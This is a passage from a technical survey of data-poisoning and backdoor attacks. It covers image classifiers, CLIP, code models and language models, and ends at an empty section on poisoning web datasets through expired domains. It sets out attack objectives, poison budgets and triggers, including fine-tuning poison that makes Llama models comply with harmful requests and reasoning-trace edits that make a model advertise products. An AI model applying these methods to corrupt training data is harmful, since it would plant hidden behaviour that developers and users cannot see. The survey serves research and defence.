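The 500 mislabelled pictures are 0.05% of all the training data, but 500 ÷ (500 + 2,260), or 18%, of the data relevant to the concept. That is close to the 20% Shan and colleagues cite for attacks that degrade a classifier in general. Poisoning a concept with simple mislabelling therefore still takes a substantial share of the relevant data, but that data is so scarce that a few examples are enough to reach that share.

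Nightshade needs fewer poisoned examples because they all push the model toward the same change, whereas clean pictures vary so much that their effects partly cancel out. The attacker picks captions that focus on the target concept, such as "dog", and generates typical pictures of something else, such as a cat. They then alter real dog pictures slightly until an open model's image encoder produces features for them similar to those of the cat pictures. To a person, each altered picture still looks like a dog with a correct caption.

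About 100 such images were enough to corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a large open model, and 50 had a success rate of 70–80%. The pretrained models had already seen an average of 986,000 clean examples per concept, but Shan and colleagues attacked these models while updating them on only 100,000 new pairs. If the new pairs had the same mix of subjects as a pretraining set of 600 million, only about 160 of them were about the concept, and 100 poisoned images would make up 38% of its new examples.

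A model trained from scratch on the full dataset would be harder to poison. In the tests with the smaller model, the number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion to the clean data on the concept and averaged 2% of it. Images related to "dragon" make up 0.104% of LAION-Aesthetic, or 624,000 images, so at the same ratio an attacker would need about 12,500 poisoned images for "dragon" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait". A backdoor doesn't need more poison as the clean data grows, because clean data does not contain its trigger.

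### Doubts about Nightshade in practice

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app for artists who want to discourage companies from scraping their work. The evidence that it can do this comes from models they trained or updated themselves. In their most dramatic result, Stable Diffusion XL lost its general ability to draw after they poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each. Those 25,000 poisoned images would be a fifth of the training data if they again used 100,000 clean pairs. The effect does last for a while. A model poisoned with 500 images still drew the wrong thing 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean pairs.

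A company can also clean the images before training. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers ran Nightshade images through LightShed, a system that scores an image for signs of such changes, estimates what was added and subtracts it. Glaze, an earlier tool, alters pictures to stop people from imitating an artist's style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), an updated version of Glaze gave no better protection when the imitator processed the pictures first. Glaze works against a different kind of training, so this is only indirect evidence about Nightshade. But with either tool, someone who has copied a picture can wait for a better removal method, and the artist cannot update that copy.

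### Defences during and after training

*CleanCLIP* (2023) repairs a model after training. The developer fine-tunes it on clean pairs with an extra loss that compares pictures only with altered copies of themselves, and does the same for captions. This weakens associations that the model learned only from seeing a picture and a caption together.

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced RoCLIP, a defense used during pretraining. It matches pictures with the most similar captions in a random pool instead of their own captions, so a picture of a ship with an attacker's patch on it is likely to get a caption about ships. In its developers' tests on 100,000 image-caption pairs, the success rate of backdoor attacks fell to nearly 0%.

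SafeCLIP, from *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), tries to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones from the start of training, because when 0.01% of the data was poisoned, the two could no longer be told apart after a single pass. It first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone. It then applies the image-text loss only to pairs that match well, holds back the rest as risky, and gradually admits more. This also holds back a lot of good data. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70% of the clean pairs end up in the risky group when 0.5% of the data is poisoned.

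Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, tested all three defences against a simple patch attack and their own stronger attack. They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs, of which they had poisoned 1,500 (0.3%).

| Defence | Success of a simple patch | Success of BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy with the simple patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 99.99% | 58.7% |
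| CleanCLIP | 17.1% | 99.98% | 53.7% |
| RoCLIP | 91.1% | 97.1% | 57.9% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.1% | 0.4% | 19.3% |

RoCLIP did far worse here than in its own tests, perhaps because it was built for training from scratch. SafeCLIP stopped both attacks but left a model of little use. Accuracy was only 20.9% even when Liang and colleagues ran SafeCLIP on clean data, so the poison did not cause the poor performance.

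The BadCLIP++ column shows higher success rates than a data-only attacker can achieve, because the full attack also changes the training loss. Without those changes, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time before CleanCLIP and 81.1% after it, still much higher than the 17.1% for a simple patch. The attacker achieves this by designing the trigger on a copy of the pretrained model and choosing which pictures to poison.

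### Finding the poisoned pairs

Huang and colleagues instead try to remove the poison from the dataset. They train a model on the suspect data, take random batches and look for pictures whose embeddings lie unusually far from their neighbours. When only 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned picture in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one. It then has no similar pictures around it, so using few poisoned examples makes them easier to spot.

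For the simple patch, the best detectors tested ranked a poisoned example above a clean one 99.86% of the time. Removing the most suspicious 10% of the data and retraining cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1% and hardly changed accuracy. The detectors were less reliable with a vision transformer. When the poisoned pictures also had truthful captions, they ranked the examples correctly only about 70% of the time, although that attack succeeded in just 19% of cases.

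The search also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a patch from their own model that, when added to test images, caused the model to match 92% of them to this caption. A patch reconstructed from a public model worked on 99%. They conclude that ordinary web data had created a backdoor by accident. The evidence supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because an optimised patch can sometimes fool a model that has no backdoor.

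In the tests by Liang and colleagues, one of the same detectors caught 78% of the simple patch examples and 68% of the BadCLIP++ examples. The BadCLIP++ rate would leave about 470 of their 1,500 poisoned pairs in the training set. Papers on newer defences again report very low attack success rates, such as an average of 0.39% across seven attacks in *Neural Antidote* (2025), but these results come mostly from the developers' own tests.

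Some of those tests also use far more poison than an outsider could place in a web crawl. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, repaint suspicious parts of each picture before classifying it, without changing the model. This cut attack success to as little as 1.05%, but they had fine-tuned the models with 10% of the images poisoned, a thousand times the fraction that Carlini and Terzis needed.

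## Can an attack work when the labels are correct?

Most of the attacks described so far pair an input with a false label, which anyone who looks at the pair can spot. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 mislabelled images in a training set of 50,000. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, used it to score every image in the set, and inspected the 300 whose labels fitted worst. About 20 of these were poison, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

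### Control over inputs, labels or both

Someone who publishes a captioned picture controls both the input and the label. So does a contractor who writes prompts and answers for a fine-tuning dataset.

Other attackers control only the inputs. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who leaves pictures on the web for a company to scrape and label. A retailer could likewise influence an organisation's spam filter by emailing people who work there. Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from other firms' antivirus products, so a person who submits a malicious file does not choose its label.

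By contrast, an annotator who labels items that someone else selected controls the labels but not the inputs. So does an outside firm that labels a client's data.

### Feature collision

An attacker who controls only inputs can change what a network computes from a picture without visibly changing the picture, as Nightshade does. Most layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between the classes in that feature space. Shafahi and colleagues start with a target t, which is a picture they want the model to get wrong, such as a particular aeroplane. They also choose a base b, an ordinary picture from the class they want the target to end up in, such as a frog. If f(x) stands for the features of picture x, the poisoned picture is:

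> p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the aeroplane. The second keeps its pixels close to the frog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person who sees the result correctly labels it "frog".

To see why this moves the boundary, suppose the last layer calculates a score w · f(x) + c and the model outputs "frog" when the score is positive. The scores of the poison p and the target t differ by at most ‖w‖ × ‖f(p) − f(t)‖, which is close to zero after the collision. Training adjusts w and c until the poison falls on the frog side, and the aeroplane falls there too because its score is nearly the same. The aeroplane is not in the training set, so no example directly counteracts this.

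The argument works best in transfer learning, where the developer freezes all but the last layer of a pretrained network. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on such a network, using 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and a single poisoned picture. They repeated it with 1,099 different targets, and it succeeded every time. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The setup favoured the attacker, since the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit any single odd example. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible.

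If the developer trains all the layers, f changes too, and training can separate the poison's features from the target's. This happened when Shafahi and colleagues used one poisoned frog image to attack a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The early layers adjusted until the poison's features looked like a frog's again, while the features of the target aeroplane stayed where they were.

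Shafahi and colleagues had more success with 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the dataset, made from 50 different base pictures. Each had a faint copy of the target blended in at up to 30% opacity, and the network could not easily separate all of them from the target. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time in getting a bird classified as a dog. But they started from pretrained weights and trained for only ten more passes at a low learning rate, so this "end-to-end" result does not cover training from scratch. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that feature collision fails when the victim trains from scratch. The attacker also needs to know the victim's feature extractor, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the method as reliable only in that white-box setting.

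### Backdoors with correct labels

Feature collision affects one chosen picture, while a backdoor has to work on any picture with the trigger. The obvious clean-label version is to paste the trigger onto pictures that already belong to the target class, such as putting the yellow square from the earlier example on 50 real trucks. This barely works, because the model can already recognise a truck by its wheels and cab and gains little from learning the square. When Turner and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with the trigger on 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 pictures.

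They solved this by making the natural features less useful. Before adding the trigger to a picture x with correct label y, they replaced it with:

> x_adv = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises L(x′, y)

Here L is the loss of a separate model that the attacker has trained. The altered picture looks the same to a person but resembles another class to a network, so the trigger becomes the easiest way for the network to predict the correct label. The distance limit was 300 across 3,072 colour values, each from 0 to 255, which allows a typical change of about 5 per value. With 75 such pictures, 0.15% of the dataset, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes.

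Turner and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the trigger from the poisoned pictures during training. The model's loss on these pictures stayed high, so it had not learned to recognise them without the trigger. Obscuring the content with heavy random noise weakened the attack. A model that learns the trigger only from pictures with no clear content does not learn to follow it over clear content, such as a dog, that indicates a different label.

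The 75-picture result depends on a conspicuous trigger and on training without data augmentation. Augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping pictures, made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Turner and colleagues therefore put a fainter version in all four corners, and then needed at least 300 pictures, or 6% of the target class.

The trigger was still present in the training data, where a careful checker might find it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed it, so the victim doesn't see the trigger until the attacker uses it. They used feature collision again, but matched each poisoned picture to a picture from another class with the trigger pasted on. In a two-class test with 800 clean pictures per class, 100 poisoned pictures made the model misclassify 56% of the pictures with the trigger, compared with about 1%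 for a clean model. With 1,000 classes and 400 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 36% of the time. In these tests the victim used a feature extractor that the attacker knew, and the attack weakened when the victim retrained more layers.

Sleeper Agent was the first hidden-trigger attack to work against networks trained from scratch. It does not match features, which change throughout training, but gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. The attacker works out the gradient that would teach a surrogate model to misclassify pictures with the trigger, and alters the poisoned pictures to minimise:

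> A = 1 − cos(gradient from the poisoned pictures, gradient the attacker wants)

When A is close to 0, ordinary training on correctly labelled pictures pushes the weights the way the attacker wants. Souri and colleagues also chose the pictures with the largest gradients and retrained the surrogate several times on the poison they had made so far. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with each colour value changed by at most 16 out of 255:

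| Poisoned pictures | Share of the dataset | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.5% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.3% |

All of the poisoned pictures were in one class of 5,000, so 500 of them made up a tenth of that class. The success rates are based only on pictures from one chosen source class, whereas Turner and colleagues counted pictures from all the other classes. In these runs, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim.

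Narcissus, an attack from 2022, optimises the trigger instead of the pictures that carry it. The trigger is a pattern that already pushes a picture towards the middle of the target class. According to *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023), the attacker needs to know only the training data of that one class. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) adds that the attacker can use a surrogate model and pictures from outside the victim's dataset in place of the rest of the training data. The attack therefore suits an outsider who can collect pictures of one subject but doesn't know what else the developer is training on.

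### When the label is an answer

In text classification, the label is still a separate tag, such as "positive" for a film review. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a "no-overlap" attack on text classifiers developed by Wallace and colleagues. None of the poisoned sentences contain the trigger words, yet the trained model gives the attacker's answer when those words appear. As in Sleeper Agent, the attacker designs the poison based on its effect on the gradient. A developer who later discovers the trigger cannot find the poison by searching the training data for those words. The labels may still be wrong, so an attacker who has to get past a human checker needs to keep the labels correct as well as hide the trigger.

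In supervised fine-tuning, the prompt is the input and the desired answer serves as the label. The same person usually writes both, so the attacker only has to write answers that a checker will accept.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, tested how little a poisoned answer needs to contain for an attack to work. They took harmful requests that a model had refused, added one arbitrary word as a trigger and gave "Sure" as the entire answer. The dataset also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal, and the rest was ordinary instructions. None of the answers contained harmful content. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, two Llama models (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) began almost every answer to a triggered request with "Sure" and went on to give harmful content in 60–80% of cases. For the smaller model, the rate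 without the trigger was below 15%.

The threshold stayed near 50 poisoned examples as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000, consistent with the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.5% of the largest, so Tan and colleagues' description of the poison as less than one percent of the data is accurate only for the larger datasets. The attacker also has to supply the matching refusals, which doubles the number of examples, unless the developer's own data already contains enough of them.

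Tan and colleagues call this "benign-label" poisoning to distinguish it from a clean-label attack. A filter that scans answers for harmful content finds nothing, but a person who reads a harmful request, a stray word and the answer "Sure" would probably object. When they removed the harmful requests from the training data and attached "Sure" to harmless ones, the success rate for the 1-billion-parameter Llama fell to about 20% with the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

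*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters the reasoning traces in training examples but leaves the questions and final answers unchanged. A reasoning trace is the written working between question and answer. Developers train reasoning models on examples that include these traces, and many download the datasets from public sites. Chaudhari and colleagues used a language model to insert mentions of an invented textbook into the traces of ten organic chemistry problems in a set of 1,000 examples, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the set. When users asked that model for chemistry study materials, it recommended the book 79% of the time, although no training question had asked for a recommendation. It never recommended the book for other subjects. With 20 altered traces (2%), the rate rose above 80%.

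The effect also carried over to unrelated subjects. Chemistry traces that mentioned a commercial privacy service led the model to recommend it in 69% of answers about online privacy. In a separate test with 200 altered traces among 20,000 coding examples, 98% of the model's programs for one kind of task imported a library by the wrong name, and an attacker could publish a library under that name. False beliefs were harder to plant, probably because the model's pretraining data contained the correct information. The model repeated an incorrect account of a chemical concept in 43% of answers and exaggerated the anonymity of privacy services in 22%.

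Chaudhari and colleagues stress that the poisoned model scored more than ten percentage points higher on two reasoning benchmarks and about ten on a third, which could encourage developers to use the dataset. But they compare it with a model that had no reasoning training, so the gain comes from the dataset as a whole and not from the poison. Whether the labels are clean is also debatable. The model learns to write the trace as well as the answer, so the trace, including the advertisement in it, is part of the label. A check of final answers would pass every example, but someone reading the full trace might notice that a privacy service has nothing to do with a chemistry problem.

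### Attackers who control only labels

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case, in which the attacker can change labels but not inputs. Linear classifiers separate two classes with a flat boundary. The paper looks for the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits the resulting labels and gives the wanted answer on a chosen input. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues proved that finding this minimum is NP-complete, so no efficient method is likely to exist for large datasets. To get an upper limit, they added many copies of the chosen input with the wanted label, trained a classifier and counted the original examples it got wrong. The attacker would flip the labels of those examples.

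In one case, flipping two labels among more than a thousand handwritten digits was enough to get a 0 classified as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% to just over 31% of the labels.

The low figures overstate the risk, because training may not find a classifier that gives the attacker's answer even if one exists. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, the chosen input got the wanted answer in 17% to 55% of cases in the five datasets where the average share of labels flipped was below 5%, and in 93% to 100% of cases in the eight where it was above 12%. An annotator who labels only a small share of a dataset could not flip that many labels, and might never be assigned the examples that matter.

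### What correct labels cost the attacker

Only a few experiments compare correct and false labels under the same conditions. Saha and colleagues ran their hidden-trigger attack alongside a standard one like the yellow-square example. The victim, the ten pairs of classes and the number of poisoned pictures were the same. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that the model misclassified:

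| Poisoned pictures | False labels, visible trigger | Correct labels, hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

These differences are too small to matter, since the results varied by around 15 percentage points between pairs of classes. Using correct labels barely weakened the attack here, but the attacker knew the victim's frozen feature extractor.

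For training from scratch, the best comparison comes from Turner and colleagues, who also reproduced the standard attack on CIFAR-10. That attack was very effective with 75 mislabelled pictures, while 75 correctly labelled ones gave a success rate above 50% for only half of the classes. Using correct labels therefore makes the attack less reliable or requires more pictures, though the difference is far smaller than the failure of the plain trigger would suggest. The attacker also has to train a model to design the poison, which an attacker who can write false labels does not need to do.

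The language-model experiments differ too much in their goals to give a similar figure. The two closest both used GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues got it to comply with harmful requests by poisoning its fine-tuning data. Tan and colleagues used poisoned examples in which the answer was only "Sure". The model learned to say "Sure" and stop, and even 400 of these examples produced almost no harmful content.

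## How much must the attacker know about the model being trained?

The single-picture attack by Shafahi and colleagues worked because they knew the exact feature extractor the victim would use. Few outsiders know that much. They may know the model's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers), its starting weights, the training settings, the clean data or the defences, but knowing one does not imply knowing another. For example, a company that fine-tunes a public model reveals the architecture and starting weights by naming the model, but it can still keep its data secret.

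### "Gray-box" and "black-box" vary between papers

Researchers usually summarize what the attacker knows about the model with the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box, but they define these labels differently. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) and *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) present attacks on image classifiers. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) presents attacks on models that read or repair program code.

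| | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Not used | Architecture known; starting weights, data order and random image changes unknown | A commercial service with an undisclosed model |
| Feng and colleagues | Architecture and type of data known | Task and type of data known, architecture known only roughly | Task, model and data unknown |
| Lee and colleagues | Architecture, settings and data all match the victim's | Not used | One of the three differs |

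Feng and colleagues therefore classify an attacker who has the right data but the wrong architecture as gray-box, while Lee and colleagues classify the same attacker as black-box. Feng and colleagues would classify the gray-box attacker in *Witches' Brew* as white-box.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed describing the attacker's knowledge and abilities in four separate parts. FAIL stands for the features the attacker knows the model uses, what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and the training instances, and leverage, meaning the features the attacker can change. They tested the scheme with an attack called StingRay, which takes examples that already have the label the attacker wants and gives them a few features of the target.

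Against an Android malware detector with 545,333 features, StingRay succeeded half the time when the attacker knew everything, but at most 12% of the time when the attacker's surrogate model used only 20% or 60% of the features. Some attacks that worked on the surrogate failed on the real detector. Against an image classifier, attacks built on surrogates with fewer or narrower layers worked about as well as those built on an exact copy. But that test favored the attacker, because the victim updated an already trained network on small batches of images that were at least one-eighth poison.

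Full knowledge did not help much when the attacker could influence few of the features. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a program that predicts data breaches from public signs of poor security. The attack succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario, but only 5% of the time with this limit on features.

### A fixed trigger needs almost no knowledge

The attacker with the yellow square does not need to know which network the developer will train, because any network is likely to learn the square. Feng and colleagues list the standard patch attack as working with any model and requiring none of the victim's data. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used also follow a fixed pattern and can be written without consulting a model.

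Knowledge can still reduce the budget. Lee and colleagues asked whether an attacker can use a surrogate, which they call a scoring model, to choose which examples to poison. In their main test, the victim fine-tunes CodeBERT, a pretrained code model, on 21,854 C and C++ functions to recognise vulnerable ones. The attacker inserts a trigger into some vulnerable functions and labels them safe. The triggers do not change what the program does. One is a statement that never runs, and another replaces a number with an equivalent calculation.

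The attacker starts with a random set of functions, trains the scoring model for one pass with those functions poisoned, and gives each a score:

> score = | log p(safe | function with trigger) − log p(safe | same function with the trigger neutralised) |

Neutralising the trigger means masking it or replacing it with something harmless. A high score means the trigger changes the prediction a lot, whatever the rest of the function contains. The attacker replaces the lowest-scoring functions with new random ones and repeats this for ten rounds.

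With a never-run statement as the trigger, poisoning 21 functions (0.1% of the data) had a success rate of 70.7% when the attacker chose the functions with a scoring model, and 60.6% when the attacker chose them at random. A model trained without poison already called 56.7% of these triggered functions safe, because it was a weak classifier with an accuracy of 63%. Poisoning 65 randomly chosen functions (0.3%) raised the success rate to 89.6%, so an attacker gains more from placing 44 more examples than from building a scoring model.

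Lee and colleagues then made the scoring model differ from the victim in one respect at a time. These are the success rates with 65 poisoned functions and CodeBERT as the victim:

| Scoring model | Equivalent calculation | Never-run statement |
|---|---|---|
| None, victim not poisoned | 58.1% | 56.7% |
| None, functions chosen at random | 60.4% | 89.6% |
| Matches the victim | 67.8% | 93.5% |
| Different architecture (CodeT5) | 64.8% | 91.2% |
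| Different learning rate and batch size | 64.4% | 92.6% |
| Trained on half of the victim's data | 70.7% | 86.2% |
| Trained on a quarter of the victim's data | 78.0% | 95.0% |

When the attacker assumed the wrong architecture, the poison's effect fell by at most 3.0 percentage points, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the method transfers between architectures. But for the equivalent calculation, the poison added only 9.7 points even with the right architecture, so the mismatch removed nearly a third of its effect.

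The results for partial data are harder to interpret. Less data gave a better result for one trigger, and Lee and colleagues do not identify the cause. Chance may explain part of it, since they ran each setting only three times. In a second task, repairing code, random choice gave results from 57.8% to 81.9% depending on the share of data available, even though random choice uses no scoring model.

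A real attacker would probably have the wrong architecture, settings and data all at once, and Lee and colleagues did not test that combination. Their attacker with a quarter of the data still has more than 5,000 of the victim's training examples.

### Causing an error on an unmodified input

An attacker who can write false labels also needs little knowledge of the model to make it misclassify a specific, unaltered picture. Chen and colleagues did this with five noisy copies of one photograph. If the labels have to be correct, the attacker must find other pictures that affect the weights in the same way, which requires a model of the victim.

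Feature collision matches a poisoned picture to the target in one network's feature space, and the match may not hold in another network. Convex Polytope, the attack introduced in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures instead. With f(x) for a picture's features, as before, the attacker wants:

> f(t) ≈ Σ_j c_j × f(p_j), where every c_j ≥ 0 and they add up to 1

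The last layer's score for the target t is then approximately a weighted average of its scores for the poisons p_j. If training puts all the poisons on the "frog" side of the boundary, the target ends up there too. The attacker looks for poisons that make this happen in several surrogates at once, hoping it will also happen in the victim. Bullseye Polytope, from 2020, makes all the weights c_j equal. This puts the target in the middle of the poisons, so a small difference between networks is less likely to push it outside.

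Both methods assume that the victim's features stay nearly fixed. Geiping and colleagues tried the Bullseye objective on networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the images poisoned. It succeeded 78.75% of the time on a six-layer network but only 3.75% on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. They also allowed smaller changes to the images in the ResNet-18 test than in the six-layer one.

### Looking ahead through training

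Huang and Geiping (2020) returned to the bilevel problem in *MetaPoison* and approximated it. The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate, simulates two training steps on data that includes the current poison, and measures how close the surrogate is to misclassifying the target. The attacker then differentiates through those steps to find which way to change each poisoned pixel. Averaging over 24 surrogates at different stages of training keeps the poison from depending on one set of weights.

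MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack on deep networks to work when the victim trained from scratch. Huang and Geiping report that the poison worked even when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture or training settings. It also worked on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained models on customers' data without revealing their design. But Geiping and colleagues estimate that one attack takes as much computation as about 8,900 training passes through the dataset. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, they estimate that it would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor.

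### Matching the target's gradient

*Witches' Brew* reduced this to less than four hours by not simulating training at all. The attacker downloads or trains one clean network, holds its weights fixed and calculates the gradient that would teach it the wrong label for the target t. They then look for small changes Δ_i to correctly labelled pictures x_i that minimise:

> B = 1 − cos( ∇L(t, wrong label), Σ_i ∇L(x_i + Δ_i, correct label) )

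Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and no colour value may change by more than a limit ε. Sleeper Agent later used the same idea for hidden-trigger backdoors. To see why it works, suppose the victim takes a small training step of size α. The loss for the target with the wrong label then changes by about:

> −α × (gradient for the target · gradient of the training loss)

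If the two gradients point in similar directions, ordinary training moves the model towards the attacker's answer. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss falls at every step if the alignment lasts and the steps are small enough. The attacker arranges the alignment for only one set of weights, while the victim's model passes through many others. In one run the researchers tracked, the alignment still stayed positive throughout training. Without poison it was negative, because training on clean data pushes the model away from the wrong label.

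The attacker also has to anticipate the victim's settings. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and ε = 16, the attack always worked if the victim did not flip or crop the images. When the victim did, the success rate fell to 32.5%. Simulating the flips and crops while designing the poison raised it to 91.25%.

On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the pictures with ε = 8 made a newly trained ResNet-18 give the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 80% of cases. As with Sleeper Agent, all the poison comes from a single class, and 0.05% of a 1,000-class dataset is about half of an average class. One example, in which an otter was classified as a Labrador retriever, used a budget of 0.1%, or about as many pictures as an average class contains.

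### Where transfer breaks down

Geiping and colleagues tested other architectures on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, ε = 8 and 100 different targets:

| Surrogates | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poison designed on ResNet-18 transferred well to MobileNet-V2, which has a similar architecture, but badly to VGG11. Transfer to VGG11 did not improve when more ResNets were added to the surrogate models, but it did when VGG11 itself was added, though VGG11 was then no longer an unseen architecture.

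*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis et al., 2019) helps to explain the pattern. It shows that when attacks that alter test inputs are used on another model, the strength they lose depends on how well the two models' gradients align. The surrogate's complexity is also a main factor. A very flexible model's gradients can reflect quirks that other models do not share. In poisoning, the alignment must also survive a whole training run. If the poison's gradient barely aligns with the target's in the victim network, the poison cannot overcome the clean data's push towards the correct label.

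An attack can also weaken when the victim's clean data differs from the attacker's. Suciu and colleagues found that their poison relied on particular clean examples near it, and was less effective when the victim had not trained on them.

Geiping and colleagues had a harder time attacking Google Cloud AutoML than known architectures. They uploaded nearly 950,000 ImageNet pictures, again with a poison budget of 0.1%, and had to raise ε to 32. The service trained five models. All five had the wrong label among their top five guesses for the single target tested, but only one ranked it first, the usual definition of success. The researchers call the test black-box, but their surrogate had been trained on the full ImageNet dataset, so only the model and its settings were unknown.

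### One goal with and without training access

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker who controls training with one who supplies only data. Both attackers want a language model to memorise and later reveal a secret, such as a Social Security number in somebody else's record. They know what the record looks like but have never seen the number, so they add decoy records with random numbers.

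The attacker with training access changes the loss so that the model learns to avoid the decoys:

> total loss = loss on the clean data − α × loss on the decoys

Here α sets the strength of the attack. Once the attack has made nearby numbers unlikely, the model fits the true record by memorising its number. A data-only attacker cannot insert the minus sign, and ordinary training would teach the model the decoys. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore search for a short string to put before each decoy, so that training on the two together moves the weights in roughly the opposite direction. Their search adapts the gradient-matching objective from *Witches' Brew*.

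In the best cases, the attacker with training access extracted 100% of the secrets from language models and 90% from image-text models, while the data-only attacker extracted 86% and 83%. The difference was fairly small, but the data-only attacker needs a surrogate whose architecture matches the victim's. Differentially private training, which limits and blurs the influence of each example, stopped the model from producing the secret directly under both kinds of attack.

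### What outsiders know about language models

Meta, Alibaba and Google publish the weights of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which also reveal the architecture and how the model splits text into tokens. Developers usually don't disclose the exact pretraining corpus, the mixture and order of the data, or the filters. With a closed model, even the architecture may be secret.

Published details describe existing models, but text posted on the web today can only influence later ones, whose developers may not have chosen an architecture yet. A fixed trigger phrase suits this situation better than optimised poison because it does not depend on the model's details. An attacker who knows the developer's data filters can also write text to get past them.

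An attacker knows much more about the model when a company fine-tunes a public one, because anyone can download the same starting weights and test the attack on them. The company's own data and training settings remain hidden, though, and the learning rate alone can change the number of poisoned examples needed several-fold, as it did for GPT-3.5-turbo.

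## Can bought domains and timed edits change a public dataset?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers put the poison into the training set themselves, but a real outsider has to find a way to get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this without guessing which pages somebody will collect next. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it but before users download it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a public source such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if someone reverts it minutes later.

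### Why image datasets are lists of addresses

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion captioned web images. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, so LAION, the German non-profit that built the dataset, publishes only their addresses and captions. Copyright and privacy also discourage maintainers from distributing the images. LAION argues in *Questions, answered* that EU and German law allow anyone to publish such lists of links for research. People who want to train on the dataset run a program that visits each address and saves whatever picture it finds there.

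The list fixes the caption, but the domain's owner decides which picture the address serves on the day of the download. If the owner stops paying for the domain, anyone can register it and take control of every address under it. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase fetches the new picture. The maintainer's filters don't catch the swap because they ran when the list was made.

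### What $60 and $1,000 would buy

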